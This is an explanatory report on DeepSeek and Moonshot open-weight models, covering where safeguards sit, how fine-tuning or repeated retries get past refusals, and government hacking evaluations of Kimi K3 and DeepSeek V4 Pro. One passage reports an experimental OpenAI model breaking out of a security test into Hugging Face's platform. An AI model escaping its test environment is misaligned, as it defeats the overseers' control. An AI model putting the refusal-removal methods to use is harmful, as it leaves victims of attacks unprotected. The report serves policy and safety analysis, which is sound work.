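# Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI: how far they trail American systems and whether their safeguards can be removed

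## What open weights are and where a model's safeguards sit

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese companies that build large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. They publish their best models as files that anyone can download, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer theirs only through a service. Critics say that the Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months, that a developer loses control of a model once the file is out, and that anyone running a private copy can train away its safety measures. Judging these claims requires knowing what the file contains and what stays with the developer.

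The file holds the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the weights determine each prediction. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, DeepSeek divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a vast body of text. It then learns from questions paired with answers, which shape how it responds to people. Unlike an ordinary program, the weights contain no readable rules, so there is no line forbidding help for burglars that an outsider could delete or the builder could lock.

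Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. A private operator, meaning a person or organisation that runs a downloaded model on hardware it owns or rents, therefore needs powerful equipment for the largest models, though smaller models can run on less.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The builder of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the builder's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes several levels of access to closed models. Some companies offer only an app. Others let customers' software send requests directly through an API, and a few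 let customers retrain a closed model for their own needs on the company's servers, where the company can monitor it. News stories often call open-weight models "open source", but many people reserve that term for models whose builders also share the training data and code, which is uncommon, as Stanford HAI, a university research institute, observed in *Beyond DeepSeek*.

A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can read and filter both requests and answers, and can quickly replace the model. A downloaded model can look identical to the user, but requests need never leave the operator's own machines.

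### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund he had co-founded eight years earlier. Outside investors put in $7 billion in May 2026, and by November Liang's stake had fallen to 67.4%. DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 shares V3's design but works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, and it made the company famous outside China. A preview of the V4 series came out on 24 April 2026. DeepSeek's (2026) model card lists a Pro version with 1.6 trillion weights and a Flash version with 285 billion. The finished versions came out in July and August.

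Moonshot AI is a Beijing company founded in March 2023 by Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University. Its investors include the Chinese technology groups Alibaba and Tencent. Its main series of open-weight models is Kimi. K2, with a trillion weights, came out in July 2025, and K2.5, which can also process images and video, followed in January 2026. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 on its own service only. K3 was in practice a closed model for eleven days, until Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot also released K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more of the later training, on its service first. That was in October, and the weights were out by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases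 Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Four places for a safeguard

A builder can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, a practice called data filtering. DeepSeek describes filters that screen out hate speech, pornography and violence, among other things. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights. Only the builder can filter, and every copy of the released weights has the resulting gap in its abilities. An operator who wants to fill the gap has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later, though it can also remove some useful abilities. Filtering seems to work better on whole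 fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Refusal training comes in the later stage. The builder trains the model on examples of harmful requests paired with the desired responses, until the model declines such requests by itself. This safeguard is also included in the file, because the training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned. An unaltered copy on a private server will still decline many harmful requests. But anyone with the file can change the weights, and fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) can undo the refusals.

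Service-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on the provider's servers. They are not included in the download. The provider can tighten or loosen them at any time for every user of its service at once, but it cannot impose them on services run by others.

The remaining safeguard is the licence, the legal text that comes with the file. DeepSeek's original terms for V3 prohibited military use, harming minors and generating false information, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, a news article on the release. V4's weights have no such list of prohibited uses. They come under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets people use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Customers of DeepSeek's hosted version must accept separate terms of service. Moonshot AI's K3 licence expressly allows fine-tuning and requires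 users to obey the law. Its other main conditions concern large businesses and the display of the Kimi name, and they don't apply to purely internal use. Only the builder can set new terms for its next model, but recipients can ignore the terms because a licence has no technical effect on what the model does. At most, it lets the builder take legal action against someone it has managed to identify.

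### One request on a hosted model and on a private copy

Suppose that in 2025 someone who has accepted the terms of service on DeepSeek's own service asks R1 for a program that steals saved passwords from an office's computers. Whether R1 can write the program depends on what it learned from its training data, and whether it will depends on its refusal training. Assume that it does.

The company's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the checks that remained. Software compared the user's message with a list of keywords. If it found a match, it sent the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written standards, one of which covers cybercrime. V3 checked whether the answer broke any of them, and the system used the result to decide whether to retract the exchange. A provider that monitors its users can also block someone who keeps trying to get prohibited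 answers.

To measure the effect of this outer layer, DeepSeek's researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk, translated them into English, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers to all 1,120. The layer cut the share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5% for R1 and from 17.6% to 5.3% for V3. In R1's case, it caught about two-thirds of the unsafe answers that refusal training had let through. But flat rejections rose from 5.6% to 27.3% of all answers, a bigger change than the drop in unsafe ones, so the system seems to have withdrawn some acceptable answers as well.

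If the same person instead downloads R1 and runs it on a rented server, the request goes straight to the model, with no keyword list or reviewing model to screen it and no account for DeepSeek to close. R1's refusal training and the gaps in its knowledge remain, and the 25.2% is a rough guide to how well they held on plain questions before anyone tampered with the weights. If R1 refuses, the operator can rephrase the request as often as they like without being monitored, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. After fine-tuning, only the gaps in the model's knowledge limit what it can help with. The licence still applies, but DeepSeek cannot see what happens on the server, so it would not know when to enforce it.

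Many people use open-weight models through a company, other than the developer, that has downloaded the file and sells access to it. Such a host can add its own filters, and *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that developers who offer R1 as a service do so. Hosts don't have to follow this advice, and if one doesn't, all its customers use the model without added filters.

### "Once weights are private"

The weights of an open-weight model are public, and anyone can download them from a website. Each copy in use is private, because it runs on machines that the builder does not own and cannot see. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* says that anyone with enough computing power can run K3 "without interacting with its maker". People who doubt that safeguards last sometimes argue that operators can train the safety measures away "once weights are private", where "private" refers to the copy in use and not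 the published file.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that open-weight models have safeguards that are easier to remove, that their use is harder to monitor, and that their release is irreversible. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The builder of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it, whereas the provider of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone. Bengio and colleagues also mention that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

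The same privacy is a large part of the appeal. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and researchers can study a model without its builder's permission. Groups that cannot afford to train a model can adapt an existing one to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's platform. American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall (2026) reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

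### Presence, removal and capability

People often conflate three questions about these models: whether a model has safeguards, whether someone can remove them, and whether the model is capable enough for their removal to matter.

DeepSeek's safety test helps show whether safeguards are present. On the same 1,120 questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time and GPT-4o 22.0%, both with whatever outside filters their providers had in place. R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, only a little more often than GPT-4o. The test does not measure how much work it would take to remove R1's refusals. A model could refuse every harmful request in such a test and still stop refusing after a little fine-tuning.

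Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have disabled safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples. Developers have begun to work on tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard in the weights survives deliberate further training. It is uncertain how well their methods would work against real attackers, partly because the methods are hard to test reliably.

Capability is a separate matter, since a model that cannot write working malware is of little use to a criminal even if it complies with every request. This is why the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined what K3 could do in cyberattacks, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The lag behind American models is also a difference in capability. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues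 put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. Whether that is alarming depends on what the closed models of a year earlier could do, and on how much a new release adds to the risk from models already in circulation.

When OpenAI released its open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it tested how capable they would be without safeguards by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes, as an attacker might. It reported that even these versions stayed below the capability level it classes as high. This suggests that the safeguards in gpt-oss mattered less than they would in a stronger model. The result does not carry over to K3 or V4, which came out about a year later and need their own tests.

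## How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails, and how a lag in months is measured

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month the preview came out, and published the results on 1 May. It found V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, Britain's AISI put the lag at about five months on one kind of hacking test and longer on another. These figures conflict less than they seem to, for reasons that depend on how testers convert scores into months.

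### What CAISI tested

CAISI's evaluation used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set way of marking the answers, to cover hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The hacking benchmark uses 285 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a program to find a hidden piece of text. In software engineering, the model had to fix reported faults in real projects (SWE-Bench Verified) and rewrite small programs in another programming language (PortBench). The science benchmarks contain olympiad problems and graduate-level questions, and the mathematics benchmarks contain problems for advanced high-school students. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract puzzles. DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, or on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used, which few outsiders have seen.

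CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the maximum amount of reasoning. To check for mistakes in the setup, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. The table gives the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
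| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (software) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 | 99 |
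| Overall score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

V4 Pro's 32% on hacking is an estimate from a subset of the challenges. It beat Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience. V4 Pro did much worse on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and its overall score was 199 points lower.

### From scores to months

CAISI calculates the overall score using item response theory, a statistical method for marking human exams, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model that solves tasks most others fail is probably capable, and a task that capable models fail is probably hard, so the method estimates ability and difficulty together from the whole table of results.

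Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. CAISI assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results, which for this evaluation came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model can get an overall score without a result on every benchmark. Each of the five fields has equal weight, and so does each benchmark within a field. ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine in abstract reasoning, so it counts for about as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together.

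The odds of success are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, and under this formula they equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. One number can therefore express the gap between them. CAISI scales that number as chess ratings do, so a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success, and a 200-point lead means about 3.16 times (the square root of ten).

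To convert a gap in points into months, CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line to the American frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, explains this step most fully. A model counts as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. The line begins with OpenAI's o1, because frontier models from then on could reason at length before answering. A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between the date when the American line reaches that model's score and the model's own release date.

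Suppose a new frontier model on the trend line solves 76% of a set of equally difficult tasks. Its odds of solving a task are 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. A model 200 points lower has odds about 3.2 times worse, or about 1 to 1, so it solves about 50%. If the frontier gains 40 points a month (an illustrative figure), it was at the weaker model's level five months ago, so that model's lag is five months.

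On easier tasks, the same 200-point gap produces a smaller difference in scores. If the frontier model solves 97% of tasks, its odds are about 32 to 1. The weaker model's odds are then about 10 to 1, so it still solves 91%. This is one reason the mathematics benchmarks, on which all three models in the table scored at least 92%, are a poor measure of the lag.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier advances. If the frontier gained 25 points a month instead of 40, the same 200-point gap would be eight months instead of five. When the frontier speeds up, the lag can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same or grows.

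V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by almost exactly the 200 points in the example, but by late April Opus 4.6 was no longer the frontier. GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher, so its odds of success on any given task are about fourteen times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 lies close to the American line, a lag of eight months implies that the frontier was gaining nearly 60 points a month. Comparing V4 Pro with a single earlier model gives much the same lag, since CAISI found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

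The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about two weeks at that speed. That margin doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of benchmarks or the formula. The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is only roughly true of V4 Pro because it is close to the frontier in mathematics and far from it in hacking. Using different benchmarks could change the measured lag by months.

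### DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old at the time. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results. V4 Pro fell well behind on three benchmarks that DeepSeek's report did not include: the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

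One possible reason is that questions from public benchmarks end up in training data, which inflates the scores. That can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI's hacking benchmark is public too and V4 Pro still did poorly on it. Developers may also concentrate on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure, so their models improve less at everything else.

CAISI has a stake in the result. When its parent body, NIST, announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench to check the result. But CAISI fixed the benchmarks in advance and used DeepSeek's own settings, which left it less room to favour American models. Its findings on price mostly favoured DeepSeek.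 It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model that was neither much weaker nor much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

### AISI's hacking tests

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers only hacking. It compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. Its purpose was to estimate how long defenders have to prepare before the hacking abilities of today's closed models become available without the same safeguards.

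One part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding flaws in software, attacking websites, breaking codes or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen suit a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

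V4 Pro's average success rate was comparable to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four difficulty levels. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

The chart of these results can also be read less favorably for V4 Pro. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark placed it between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5, released that November. Those models marked the frontier when they were released, so on this reading V4 Pro lagged by between five and about eight and a half months.

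The other part used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The one AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

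GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was slightly less than seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even at release. V4 Pro's lag on the range was therefore at least seven months and probably more. AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months for the two models fits V4 Pro on the narrow tasks but not on the range. By late July, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, according to the joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI.

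AISI found broadly the same pattern on its other ranges, but it treats these ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because there are fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model's progress there overstates what it could do against a well-defended company.

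At list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus 4.5 run cost as much as about 70 V4 Pro runs. On narrow tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. The saving is much larger than in CAISI's comparison, largely because AISI compared V4 Pro with an expensive flagship model and CAISI compared it with a small, cheap one. A low price can partly make up for weaker ability because an attacker can afford many more attempts, but extra attempts help little at a step the model can never complete.

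V4 Pro's refusal training hardly affected the tests. The model occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by retrying the task a few times, without needing to alter the weights.

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. It also warns against applying the lags to abilities other than hacking.

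### Estimates from 2025

AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the lag on hacking had narrowed. However, the closed models that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched had all come out by February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

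CAISI's 2025 evaluations reported differences in scores. In September it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking than V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models. In December, CAISI (2025) reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the most capable Chinese model when it was released on 6 November. On one hacking benchmark it solved 40.0% of the tasks, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On one mathematics benchmark it scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. V4 Pro's results were similarly uneven five months later.

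General indices suggest a shorter lag for open-weight models and no clear narrowing. Epoch AI, a research group that also combines many benchmarks into one score, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months. It puts the average since January 2026 at four months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used outside data to give a range of four to eight months. Epoch AI also compared countries and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. That comparison covers a longer period, includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open-weight American ones.

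A change in the lag from three months to four means little given the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, at 151.6, with an error range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below GPT-5's score to above GPT-5.5's, and those models came out more than eight months apart.

The lag on hacking may have stopped shrinking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had put the previous model, GLM-5.2, only four months behind on its own narrow tasks. But Epoch AI uses different tests, so the two figures do not establish that the lag has grown.

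### Why two government bodies give different lags

Much of the disagreement between CAISI and AISI comes from the skills they tested. Both tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and found that it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 (on narrow tasks, in AISI's case), a lag of four months. When CAISI combined hacking with other fields in the same report, the closest match was GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months.

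Task difficulty probably also helps explain why CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind and AISI only five. Counting only hacking would not by itself bring CAISI's estimate down to five months, because hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest fields in CAISI's evaluation. But CAISI chose difficult challenges, while 43 of AISI's 70 narrow tasks suit people with at most three years' experience in security. On AISI's long simulated attack, V4 Pro did about as badly as CAISI's result would suggest.

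The two bodies also chose different points of comparison: AISI matched V4 Pro with individual models, while CAISI used a fitted line. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), describes three options: the nearest frontier model above the one being measured, the nearest below it, or a line fitted to all of them. The nearest model above gives the shortest lag and the nearest below the longest, and the difference can be several months when frontier releases are far apart. A fitted line avoids that choice but smooths over sudden jumps. Similar choices mattered in the dispute over Kimi K3 that July.

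Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's ability. CAISI allowed one million tokens for each hacking challenge, but its formula counts output tokens in full and most input tokens at a small fraction, so the limit is not directly comparable with AISI's 2.5 million. Small details of the set-up can also matter: GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. In the same assessment, CAISI tested the newest American models with their service-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. That is the right comparison for underlying ability, but ordinary customers use those models with the safeguards on and may get less help with hacking.

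Lags are also measured between public releases, although companies have their models earlier. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but scaling01 points out that its staff had access to some version of it from 24 February. Counting from the earlier date would add six weeks to the lag of any model that later matched it. DeepSeek also has its models before the public does, so only the difference between the two companies' delays distorts the comparison. scaling01 argues that American companies test for safety more thoroughly, which could add about a month to their real lead.

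All these estimates are based on past frontier progress, but defenders need to know how soon open-weight models will reach today's frontier, which depends on how fast those models improve. In the worked example, the 200-point gap amounted to five months because the frontier had gained 40 points a month. Open-weight models would take almost seven months to gain those 200 points if they improved by 30 points a month, or four months if they improved by 50.

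## Whether Kimi K3 closed the gap

Shortly before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, matched an American model from six months earlier. In Moonshot's benchmarks, K3 scored close to the two strongest public American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A week after the launch, British and American government testers found that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. The two results are compatible, and together with other tests they suggest that K3 trailed by about four to six months.

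### Moonshot's results and the public rankings

Moonshot AI reported results on 35 benchmarks in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), and conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Opus 4.8 (Anthropic's flagship until June) on 30. The table shows seven of the benchmarks, with scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
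|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| SWE Marathon (long software projects) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
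| CharXiv (reading charts) | 84.8 | 88.9 | 84.6 | 80.5 |

Moonshot took many of its rivals' scores from public leaderboards and those companies' announcements. It ran K3 on most of the coding tests in its own agent software, the program through which a model opens files and runs commands. That choice hardly affected K3's score on DeepSWE, which was 67.3 with the leaderboard's program and 67.5 with Moonshot's. When Fable 5 declined a request under its usage policy, Anthropic's software passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8, which may have lowered Fable 5's scores on some tests by a few points.

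The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, largely confirmed Moonshot's results, although K3 made up information more often than its predecessor. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also came first in a ranking of web-page design by Arena, another evaluation company.

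Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead*, took the Arena result as evidence that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also wrote that China had caught up and put the remaining lag at a matter of weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

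### The British and American hacking tests

None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks measured hacking. UK AISI and CAISI published joint results on Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and updated those results on 12 August.

Their first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to develop an exploit, a working attack that uses it. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. The early milestones are reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later ones involve reading and changing the program's memory and controlling what it does next. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

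The second test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. K3 also had ten runs and the same token limit. Two figures in the table, the American score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's zero, come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
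| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the range, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 earned its whole ExploitBench score from the earlier milestones. It did relatively better on the range, where it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can on its own attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A real network may be harder, because the testers built theirs with a route to the goal.

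K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro had occasionally refused a task. The results came out before the weights did, so nobody outside Moonshot had yet been able to train K3's refusals away, though it seems to have had few refusals to remove for hacking.

The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited the testers to a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models. They also switched off the American models' service-level safeguards, as CAISI had done when it tested GLM-5.2. With those safeguards on, a stronger American model might give an attacker less help than K3.

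### Why K3 did worse at hacking

One explanation is that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks. Of the 35 benchmark results it published, 24 cover vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps with tools. scaling01 noted that none cover long documents, biology or chemistry, and that they include little serious mathematics. Moonshot also left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which early results from Epoch AI put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3's poor results were therefore not limited to hacking tests.

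This kind of tuning is not necessarily cheating. In *On Kimi K3*, a review of the launch evidence, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the benchmarks modestly overstate K3's practical ability but still prove that it is a strong model. Some of its strengths seem to carry over to real work. In Moonshot's tests, K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at rewriting low-level code to run faster on AI chips, and the company reports that an early version of K3 did most of this work for its engineers.

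The Decoder suggested distillation as another cause. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few exploits. A model trained on them could match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without learning to attack V8. On this view, switching off the American models' safeguards revealed abilities that Moonshot could not have copied through a public service.

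Filtering may have contributed, but it does not explain the FrontierMath result, since Anthropic has no comparable reason to block mathematics. Programming and hacking also overlap heavily. Mowshowitz quotes a security tester, posting as s1r1us, who could not see how a company would remove hacking ability without damaging the model's ability to reason about code. Missing hacking data also did not hold back other Chinese companies for long. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. That was more than double the score of GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, but well below the 78.0% of Anthropic's Mythos 5.

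The small number of tests could also have exaggerated the difference, especially since ExploitBench covers flaws in only one program. Private tests that Mowshowitz collected gave mixed results. Malte Ubl, who ran K3 on a hacking benchmark called DeepSec, found it similar to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April, and a tier below GPT-5.6 Sol. s1r1us found it worse than Grok 4.5, from the American company SpaceXAI, on most of a set of tests that included V8 flaws and attacks on websites. K3 reached the top of an older benchmark, CyBench, but so had Opus 4.7, so CyBench is too easy to compare the two. More tests might have shown a smaller gap, but one this large would probably not have disappeared.

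Most plausibly, K3 was several months behind overall. The popular benchmarks partly hid this because they were easy or familiar. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, all four models in the first table are within about three points of each other. Hard tests showed the difference, and gaps in the training data may have made it larger for hacking.

### The distillation accusations

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using Fable to develop K3 and of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, Kratsios did not explain how the government knew that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's model.

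Anthropic had already accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, saying they had used millions of exchanges with American models as training data. A later report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. If correct, these findings make the charge against Moonshot more believable, but they don't establish that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable's answers, or how much difference that would have made.

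Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied sarcastically that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. He dated Fable's release to 1 July and K3's to 15 July. scaling01's dates put the releases 37 days apart, and Axios also placed Fable 5's release in June. K3's training data reportedly ended in early 2026, so most of its pre-training probably came before Fable's release. But Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the later stages of training, which need far less data. The timeline is evidence against K3 being a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution.

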